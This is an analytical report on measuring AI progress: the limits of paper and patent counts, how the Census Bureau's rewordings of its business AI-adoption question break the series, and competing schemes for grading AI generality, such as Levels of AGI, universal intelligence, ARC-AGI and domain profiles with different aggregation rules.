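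When two definitions give similar growth rates, analysts can drop the more expensive one in most years and run it occasionally as a check. When the growth rates differ, it is useful to read some of the documents that only one definition finds. In the patent data, those would include the robot patents found only by the keyword search and the pharmaceutical patents found only through science citations.

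### Do counts measure progress?

Even after all these corrections, counts of papers and patents largely measure how busy people are. A thousand papers may change the field less than a single important one. Quantitative evidence supports this criticism.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared counts of AI papers and patents with measures of AI performance over long periods. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The benchmark-based measures, including a broad index that combines thousands of benchmarks, doubled every two and a half to three years, which amounts to ten- to sixteenfold growth over a decade.

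They explain the slow growth of research output with a standard formula from economics, in which output $Y$ depends on computing power $K$, the number of researchers $L$ and a productivity factor $A$:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

The exponents come from the accounts of US research organisations, which spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten. If the number of researchers and their productivity stay the same, output then doubles (32^0.2 = 2), which matches the observed doubling of papers and patents every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that growth in computing power is the dominant driver of AI progress and that researchers' work is another crucial input. But output grows far more slowly than computing power, so counts of papers or patents are a poor measure of how fast the computers used in the research are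 improving.

The comparison also has other weaknesses. The benchmark index partly measures activity, because it rises when researchers introduce new tests as well as when systems do better on existing ones. A doubling of the index also has no obvious equivalent in numbers of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk find that since 2012 patents have grown as fast as the benchmark measures. The worldwide figures in the AI Index are consistent with that finding, with AI patents having a doubling time of a little under three years between 2010 and 2024, compared with about eight years for papers between 2013 and 2024. However, most of the patents granted in 2024 are Chinese, and a faster rise in filings could reflect incentives to file as much as better inventions.

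Counts can even mislead when the leading developers stop publishing. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Over the same period, its share of notable AI models kept growing, and it passed 90% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Academia still produces 68% of AI publications whose authors have a known affiliation. Companies were building nearly all the prominent systems and disclosing less about them, so someone who judged the field by its papers would wrongly conclude that universities were taking the lead from companies.

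Counts remain good evidence of research activity, such as which countries are training researchers, which topics are attracting them and how far AI has spread into chemistry or medicine. Even a paper that changes nothing shows that somebody was working on the subject. Claims about what AI systems can do require test results, and a jump in the number of papers is at most a reason to look for such results.

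## Measuring how many firms use AI

When analysts change their definition of AI, they can search old papers and patents again, but they can't change the questions that firms answered in past surveys. Most of the evidence on adoption comes from such surveys. The US Census Bureau faced this problem when it reworded its question about AI in November 2025.

The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers US businesses with employees, except farms. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. It draws a new sample each year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the number of replies at about 20,000 a round in late 2025.

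### The old question and the new one

From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether, in the last two weeks, they had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in any of its business functions". Both versions covered a two-week period and gave the same examples of AI: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition.

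The Bureau's reasons came from interviews with businesses, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some people did not think their business produced goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no and then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Both misreadings make AI use look lower than it is.

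Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. The first round with the new wording gave 17.3%. Very little of that jump can be real growth. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend of 4.4 percentage points a year to the last part of the old series. At that rate, the share would have grown by about half a point during the six weeks when a government shutdown interrupted the survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* says the survey methods and weighting did not change.

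The share has kept rising since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. The Bureau reworded the question again between those two readings, so the 4 October figure is safer to compare with 2025.

### Linking the two series

Anyone who wants to know how much AI use has grown since 2023 has to convert the old figures to the new wording. The survey's first reading, in September 2023, was 3.7%. One way to convert it is to assume that the *ratio* between the two wordings has always been what it was in autumn 2025:

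$$3.7 \times \frac{17.3}{10} = 3.7 \times 1.73 \approx 6.4\%$$

The other is to assume that the *difference* has always been the same:

$$3.7 + (17.3 - 10) = 3.7 + 7.3 = 11.0\%$$

| | Linked by ratio | Linked by difference |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Increase since 2023, in points | 18.2 | 13.6 |
| Increase since 2023, as a multiple | 3.8 times | 2.2 times |

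The same answers therefore imply that AI use has either nearly quadrupled or a little more than doubled. Subtracting the half point of real growth from the jump changes these multiples only slightly, to 4.0 and 2.3.

Each method implies something about 2023 that someone could in principle have checked. The ratio implies that for every 100 firms using AI in production, another 73 used it only outside production. The difference implies that 7.3% of all firms used AI only outside production, about twice as many as used it in production. The second figure seems high for less than a year after ChatGPT's release, but the figures for separate industries make it more plausible.

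Allen reports how much the new wording raised the figure in five large industries. It added 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing, which implies old figures of about 22.6% and 4.7%. Neither the ratio nor the difference is constant, but the ratio varies much more, and it is largest where few firms had said yes to the old question, as was true of the whole country in 2023. Applying manufacturing's ratio of 2.59 to the 2023 figure would raise it to 9.6%, much closer to the difference method's estimate. However, manufacturers in 2025 had had three years to start using chatbots for marketing and paperwork, unlike firms in 2023.

 

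As with the patent counts, a monitor can publish the growth since 2023 as a range, from 2.2 to 3.8 times, and name the two assumptions. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey of small businesses, reported in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), the share using AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 66% in 2026, or 2.9 times. That falls inside the range, but it is weak support because the Chamber's levels are so much higher.

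The relationship between narrow and broad measures of AI use in one country is a poor guide to that relationship in another. Eurostat's survey covers both AI use in production and AI use for any purpose, and in Europe the second figure is on average five times the first. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used this relationship to predict the result of a broader question in the United States. It predicted 34% from the early 2025 figure of 7%, and would have predicted 45.4% from October's 10%, but the actual result was 17%.

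### What asking both questions would have settled

If the Bureau had asked the same firms both questions in November 2025, neither real growth nor changes in who replied would have affected the size of the jump. The answers would also have shown which firms, by industry and size, said yes only to the new question. Any firm that said yes only to the old question would have misread something, since production is a business function. Half the firms would have needed to see the old question first, in case seeing the broader new question affects how people read the old one.

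A single overlap would still not have settled the figure for 2023, because assuming a constant ratio and assuming a constant difference give the same result at the point where the series meet. Choosing between them requires a second overlap at another level of AI use. When the new wording gives 24.6%, the old one should give 14.2% if the ratio is constant and 17.3% if the difference is. With 10,000 replies to the old question, sampling error would be under one percentage point before allowing for weighting, so even a late test could tell these apart. It would show how the gap changes as AI use rises, which is the best available guide to how it changed earlier.

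The Bureau does not appear to have run such a test. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* describes plans for up to 30 interviews about a new set of AI questions. The interviews would give priority to firms that already reported using AI and include little probing of the existing core questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) records that two rounds of these interviews ended on 20 June 2025. Interviews on this scale can show that some people misread a question, but they can't measure how common the misreading is.

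The Bureau could still compare the same firms' answers to the old and new questions. It keeps each sample for a year, so many firms that answered the old question in summer 2025 probably answered the new one that winter. Their two answers would be at least twelve weeks apart, so the Bureau would have to subtract real growth in AI use from the difference, which would be about one percentage point if the old trend continued.

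Its supplement on AI, which ran from November 2025 to early 2026, asked about 15 separate business functions, but the answers about production cannot be used to rebuild the old series. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found production among the least common uses. The third most common, IT, applied to 41% of the firms using AI, which were 18% of all firms. Production must therefore be below 41% of 18%, or about 7% of all firms, whereas 10% had said yes to the old question. Some firms had evidently read "producing goods or services" more broadly than the supplement's "production".

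### The change to "Super Intelligence"

The second rewording came from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that from 19 October the Bureau asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", which it said was formerly called AI. The Bureau also replaced the examples with ones that include data analysis, forecasting, pricing, and generative tools for marketing or coding.

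The executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the term's legal scope, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative*. Businesses' survey answers changed nonetheless, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports these shares for the rounds before and after the order.

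| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

Measured AI use fell slightly, but among firms that gave a definite answer it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. More firms were unsure, and nobody has established why. The unfamiliar name is an obvious possible cause, but the examples changed in the same round, so comparing the two rounds cannot separate their effects.

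### Other choices hidden in "uses AI"

Most respondents have no definition of AI in mind, so they rely on the examples in the question. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write a notice may not recognise that as "natural language processing". Eurostat lists eight technologies and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of them, which gives respondents eight prompts to recall a use. But lists can also include technologies that don't always involve AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty has "robotics" among its seven categories of AI, so an executive could say yes because of a paint-spraying robot that doesn't use AI.

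A survey that asks about the last two weeks can miss firms that use AI only occasionally. An accountant who uses it only to prepare annual returns would answer no for most of the year. The result also depends on how often a firm must use AI to be counted. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 88% of small businesses had used AI at some time, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently.

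Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18% of firms, but at 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees. The rates by firm size in Willison's chart, averaged over six rounds to October 2026, show where the difference comes from. (The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of its four size classes.)

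| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The last column averages 23% when weighted by firms and 34% when weighted by jobs. The largest firms hardly affect the firm-weighted average but dominate the job-weighted one.

Comparing a share of firms with a share weighted by employment can hide years of growth in AI use. In a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms, McElheran, Li and colleagues, in *AI Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI technologies, or just over 18% when weighted by employment. Someone who compared that 18% with the Census Bureau's unweighted 18% for late 2025 would wrongly conclude that adoption had not grown in seven years.

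An employment-weighted figure also does not give the share of workers who use AI. If only the marketing team at a 10,000-person company uses AI, all 10,000 employees are counted. Employees may also use AI in firms that do not report using it. In the same Census supplement, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, five points more than the share that used it in a business function.

Measures of any use also count firms and workers that use AI only a little. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. The Bureau plans to add a few questions about generative AI and jobs to its regular questionnaire, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*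 (2026). Only businesses that report using AI will see these questions, so a business that misreports whether it uses AI will be wrongly included or left out.

### Why other surveys give other figures

Most of the figures below come from Allen's comparison of three surveys, and the employment-weighted Census figure comes from the supplement. All the figures describe the United States around the end of 2025.

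| Survey | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | Jobs in such firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Jobs in firms using language models to generate text | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Jobs in firms using any of seven technologies | 78% |

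The employment-weighted Census figure suggests that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis don't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%, although Allen thinks they probably explain most of the variation between estimates. Weighting by jobs raises the 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. The remaining 46 points separate two figures that both describe jobs in firms with AI, so they must come from something else, such as the list of technologies, the executives who answer, or which firms reply.

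Uninformed Census respondents can explain only part of the gap between the Census supplement and the executives' survey. About 10% or 11% answered "do not know", and counting all of them as users would raise the share of firms using AI to at most 29%. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. The effect of nonresponse is harder to judge. Only about 10% of businesses replied to the Census supplement, but that was still 117,000 businesses, compared with 1,032 responses to the executives' survey.

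Eurostat's figure for 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees, is slightly higher than the American one, but this doesn't show that European firms are ahead. Eurostat asks about a list of technologies, which the St. Louis Fed found probably captures uses that the American survey's single general question misses. The St. Louis Fed also found that leaving out the smallest American firms makes little difference. Surveys of workers put the United States ahead.

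Some business surveys give much higher figures because of whom they ask. Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that 86% of the small businesses it surveyed used AI, up from 56% in 2024 (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). All 2,473 respondents had been through the bank's training programme for entrepreneurs, so the results don't describe small businesses in general. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

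Payment records avoid the problem of survey wording, but they cover only some firms. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, found that 46.6% of its business customers paid for AI in December 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes more than half of "all businesses" as paying for AI by September 2026. The data cover Ramp's customers, who use digital financial tools more than other firms do, as Inc. Russia points out. The records can also miss free tools and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, so they could overstate or understate AI use.

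### Keeping a flawed question or replacing it

A flawed question can still show change if its flaws stay constant. Under the old wording, businesses' expectations for the next six months predicted the later results well, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the new wording because it meant losing the trend from 2023 to 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) lists data consistency among the criteria for choosing questions.

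The loss was worse because the old series ended with an apparent drop in AI use. On 20 November 2025 the Bureau published the last results under the old wording, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* took them as a sign of flimsy demand. It estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop among the largest firms. A few more rounds of the same question would have shown whether the drop was real. The new series shows large firms' use rising from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, but it cannot show what happened in autumn 2025.

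The argument for replacing the question is that its error probably changed over time. If firms first use AI in their products and later in marketing and accounting, a question about production misses a growing share of AI use and understates both its level and its growth. The low figures also misled researchers. According to the St. Louis Fed, early papers took them as evidence that firms were slow to adopt AI and tried to explain why workers were so far ahead.

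Replacing the question was right, because even a continuous series on production would not have measured what most readers wanted to know. Dropping the old question on the same day was avoidable, because a random tenth of the sample could have kept receiving it for another year, which would have meant one extra question per round for those businesses. The change to "Super Intelligence" is much harder to justify, since it broke the continuity of the wording without correcting any known misreading.

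### Checks for reading an adoption figure

1. Find the full question, including its examples, and the date on which it last changed. If a growth rate crosses that date, look for the method that links the two parts. If there is none, use only the growth on one side.
2. Work out what the percentage is a percentage of: firms, jobs in firms with AI, workers, or one company's customers. Two figures with different bases cannot show a trend.
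3. Look for a second threshold, such as daily use or use in more than three functions. If the publisher gives only "any use", the figure says little about how much work AI does.
4. See what happened to the people who did not know or did not reply. When "do not know" moves by more than "yes" does, the change in "yes" cannot stand by itself.
5. Average several rounds before announcing a turn. The Census figure fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February 2026 and was back at 18.9% a month later. Six rounds are a natural choice for this survey, because they include each panel once. Single industries need more caution, since their standard errors run from about one to three points.
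6. Compare the figure with one from a different kind of source, such as payments or a survey of workers. The levels will differ. If the directions differ too, check the wording and the sample before looking for an economic explanation.

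## Grading systems between narrow and general

A survey of AI use counts a firm with a trained spam filter the same as a firm whose AI agents write its software. To tell them apart, anyone monitoring AI progress has to grade the systems themselves. The obvious scale is a line from narrow AI to AGI.

A single scale from narrow AI to AGI is not enough, because performance and breadth vary separately. A chess engine that beats every human player does only one thing, while a chatbot may write letters, translate contracts and explain tax rules, all worse than a professional would. Neither is further along the scale in any useful sense. A single scale also hides whether a system has improved in performance or breadth. A chess engine that gets stronger has improved only in performance, while a chatbot that learns to read X-rays badly has mainly gained breadth. Someone who recorded both changes as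 "ten points closer to AGI" could not later work out which had happened.

### The Levels of AGI grid

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind replaced the line between narrow and general AI with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Level 0, below the five levels in the table, covers things that are not AI, such as calculators.

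| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None in 2023 |
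| 4 Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold and Stockfish at the highest level of narrow AI. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which they think it does better than the world's top scientists, and Stockfish, a chess engine, beats every human player. Deep Blue is one level lower, although it probably would not count as AI under the European Commission's guidelines.

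A current language model is harder to place. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, clearly belongs in the general column. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots no higher than Emerging because the chatbots did well at short essays and simple code but poorly at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right. Mathematics is no longer a good example of a weakness, since *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. So Astra is at least Emerging and has a fair claim to Competent. But Competent requires reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on *most* cognitive tasks, and nobody can check that without an agreed list of such tasks.

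Morris and colleagues did not supply a benchmark. They leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. Their definition requires a given level of performance on "most" tasks, but when they discuss testing, they expect the share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 160 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, or 80%. It would be rated Competent if "most" means more than half, but Emerging if the pass mark is 90%.

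How finely a benchmark's designer divides the tasks can also change a system's grade. Suppose the 40 failures all involve remembering things from one day to the next. If the designer merges them into four broader tasks, the same system passes 160 of 164, or 98%, and becomes Competent under either rule.

The percentiles also depend on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. In a hypothetical country of a million adults, 10,000 can translate from Finnish into Japanese, and a program translates better than 3,000 of them. That puts it at the 30th percentile of skilled adults, which is Emerging. Compared with all adults, it outperforms 993,000, or 99.3%, which would be Exceptional. A system described in a press release as "better than 99% of people" may therefore be one that most professionals would find poor.

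Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to approximate the performance users actually get, which can be lower than what a system is capable of. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people cannot write the prompts that produce its best work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of breadth instead of two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property. The objection is a good one for monitoring, because most of the interesting change since 2023 has been between "one scoped task" and "a wide range". But grading breadth more finely makes the missing task list matter even more, since every boundary between levels then depends on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds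 that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the grid.

### A measure that nobody can compute

It is possible to define general intelligence with no task list and no human comparison group. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did so by including every task that a computer could in principle simulate. They started from an informal definition, distilled from about 70 others: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

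$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment in the set $E$ of all computable environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some such weighting is unavoidable because an equally weighted average over infinitely many environments of unlimited complexity is impossible.

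$K$ can't be computed in general. To know that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will stop (the halting problem). Finding a short program shows that $K$ is *at most* some number, but there is no general way to show that nothing shorter exists. Without a substitute for $K$, the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests weighting environments by how quickly a computer can run them.

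It also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language the programs are written in. Changing the language changes every program's length by no more than a fixed number of bits. Theorists can often ignore that difference, but a few bits can decide a comparison between two particular agents. The example below uses invented numbers and only two environments.

| | Reward, agent A | Reward, agent B | $K$ in language 1 | $K$ in language 2 |
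|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 bits | 4 bits |

In language 1 the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A scores 0.116 and B scores 0.094. In language 2 the weights are 1/64 and 1/16, so B scores higher, with 0.070 to A's 0.020. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

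The measure remains useful in theory, but it doesn't give people monitoring AI progress a number they can publish. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use an ideal universal agent as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AGI to superintelligence.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects to using skill as a measure of intelligence. A developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, so a high score may reveal little about how the system would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

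Two programs that learn a new board game to the same standard would occupy the same cell in the Levels grid, even if one needed 20 practice games and the other 20 million. On Chollet's definition, the program that needed only 20 is far more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, because someone who learned slowly but now practises medicine, plays the cello and speaks four languages has a general ability that a measure of learning speed alone would miss.

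The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of Chollet's approach. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. In one set-up, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer.

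Whether that makes Astra an efficient learner depends on the measure. Astra was more efficient than people per action, but less efficient per dollar. The run cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for about 1,350 human attempts. Action counts also leave out what a player learned before the test began. Chollet's definition requires correcting for this. The correction would be enormous for a model trained on a large part of everything people have written, but nobody knows how to calculate it. ARC Prize addresses the problem by building the games only from basic knowledge that all players can be expected to share, which makes prior experience less useful but does not measure it.

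### Profiles over many abilities

A third approach is to divide human ability into parts and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains from the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of results on human ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. It leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total score of 100 means AGI.

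| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and gained nothing in long-term memory storage. Such storage includes recalling the plot of last weekend's film or applying a formatting rule that a user explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They warn that the total could mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing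 the profile alongside the total.

The total score depends on how cognitive abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, GPT-5's weakest area. If these three were merged into one, leaving eight equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would score about 65% instead of 57%, while GPT-4 would rise only from 27% to 29%. The team acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable.

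GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people or has covered 57% of the distance to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish scores for a sample of people on the same tasks, and they describe a score of 100% as mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. They specify tasks with examples and let graders use the best tests available. This makes their definition hard to game, but two graders could score the same model differently. The scores are also old by the field's standards, so anyone who wants to track a trend needs newer models graded by the same rules.

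The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in June 2025, rate each ability separately. There are nine scales, including language, social interaction, vision, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence, each with five levels, the fifth of which corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings put the best systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Policymakers can read the level descriptions without knowing any benchmark, and the scales cover the physical skills that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. But the levels are only ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, so an average of the nine ratings would have no clear meaning.

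Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists eight basic faculties (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Several of these had no domain of their own in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, which, for example, spread social skills over three domains.

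The larger change is in the human comparison. Burnell and colleagues want a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to take the same tests as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. This provides the missing human scores, but it changes what a percentile means, because the 2023 grid compared systems with skilled adults. The Finnish–Japanese translator would go from the 30th percentile to above the 99th. Combining grades from the two Google DeepMind schemes into one series will therefore introduce a break.

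Burnell and colleagues give no total score. They describe three kinds of profile: below the median person in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. Their published examples are hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. The team was working with academics on private tests. This is the best designed of the schemes, but the only one that can't grade any system until those tests exist.

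### One profile, three totals

People will combine the scores in a profile even if its publisher does not, so the rule for combining them deserves as much care as the tests. The two systems below are invented, and their scores are out of 100, where 100 is the level of a well-educated adult.

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 98 | 65 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 65 |
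| Mathematics | 100 | 65 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 65 |
| Working memory | 90 | 65 |
| Long-term memory storage | 4 | 65 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 92 | 65 |
| Vision | 95 | 65 |
| Hearing | 96 | 65 |
| Speed | 30 | 65 |
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 65 |
| Minimum | 4 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a low score reduces it more than it reduces the arithmetic mean. The minimum is the lowest score. System A looks nearly general by the arithmetic mean, middling by the geometric mean and hardly started by the minimum. A leads B by 15 points on the arithmetic mean but trails it on the other two.

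Each rule suits some way of using a system. If the scores are chances of success and every job draws on a single domain chosen at random, the share of jobs done correctly is the arithmetic mean of the scores, and A does better, at 80% against 65%. An employer who can give the memory work to a person gets an even higher success rate from A. People do divide work this way, so the case for the arithmetic mean is stronger than its critics tend to allow.

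Now suppose that every job requires all ten domains once and fails if any of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores:

$$\text{A: } 0.98 \times 1.00 \times \dots \times 0.30 \approx 0.8\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.65^{10} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The geometric mean is the tenth root of this product, so it ranks systems by their chance of finishing such a job. Long projects for an autonomous agent are closer to this case than to the first.

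The minimum suits anyone who needs assurance that a system has no serious gap, such as a regulator deciding whether it may work without supervision. It also matches the ordinary meaning of "general" rather well. Burnell and colleagues apply something like it when they treat a lag in any one faculty as proof that a system doesn't match human generality. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the minimum within each family of tasks, scoring an agent by its worst result across that family's sets of tests.

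Grading a system by its minimum score hides nearly all progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a monitor using this rule would have reported no change between 2023 and 2025. The minimum also tends to fall as testers add finer categories, because any system will lack at least one of a thousand abilities. And because the minimum depends on a single measurement, one badly designed test can determine the grade.

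Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the arithmetic mean on the ground that human abilities depend on each other, so that brilliance in one cannot make up for the absence of another. He places all three rules in one family,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

in which $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, $p$ close to 0 the geometric mean, and a very large negative $p$ the minimum. Instead of choosing one value he averages the results from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, although the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues publish add up to 57.)

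A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5, whose only zero is for memory, a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing that zero with 1 point out of 100 would give 39%, more than twice as much, even though no memory test could distinguish the two replacement scores. A monitor who uses the geometric mean should therefore publish the replacement score with the result, and set it at the smallest score that the tests can reliably detect.

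Fourati cites GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games described above, as outside support for the 24%. Those scores were between about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over a family of means have no common unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a score that matched a different rule.

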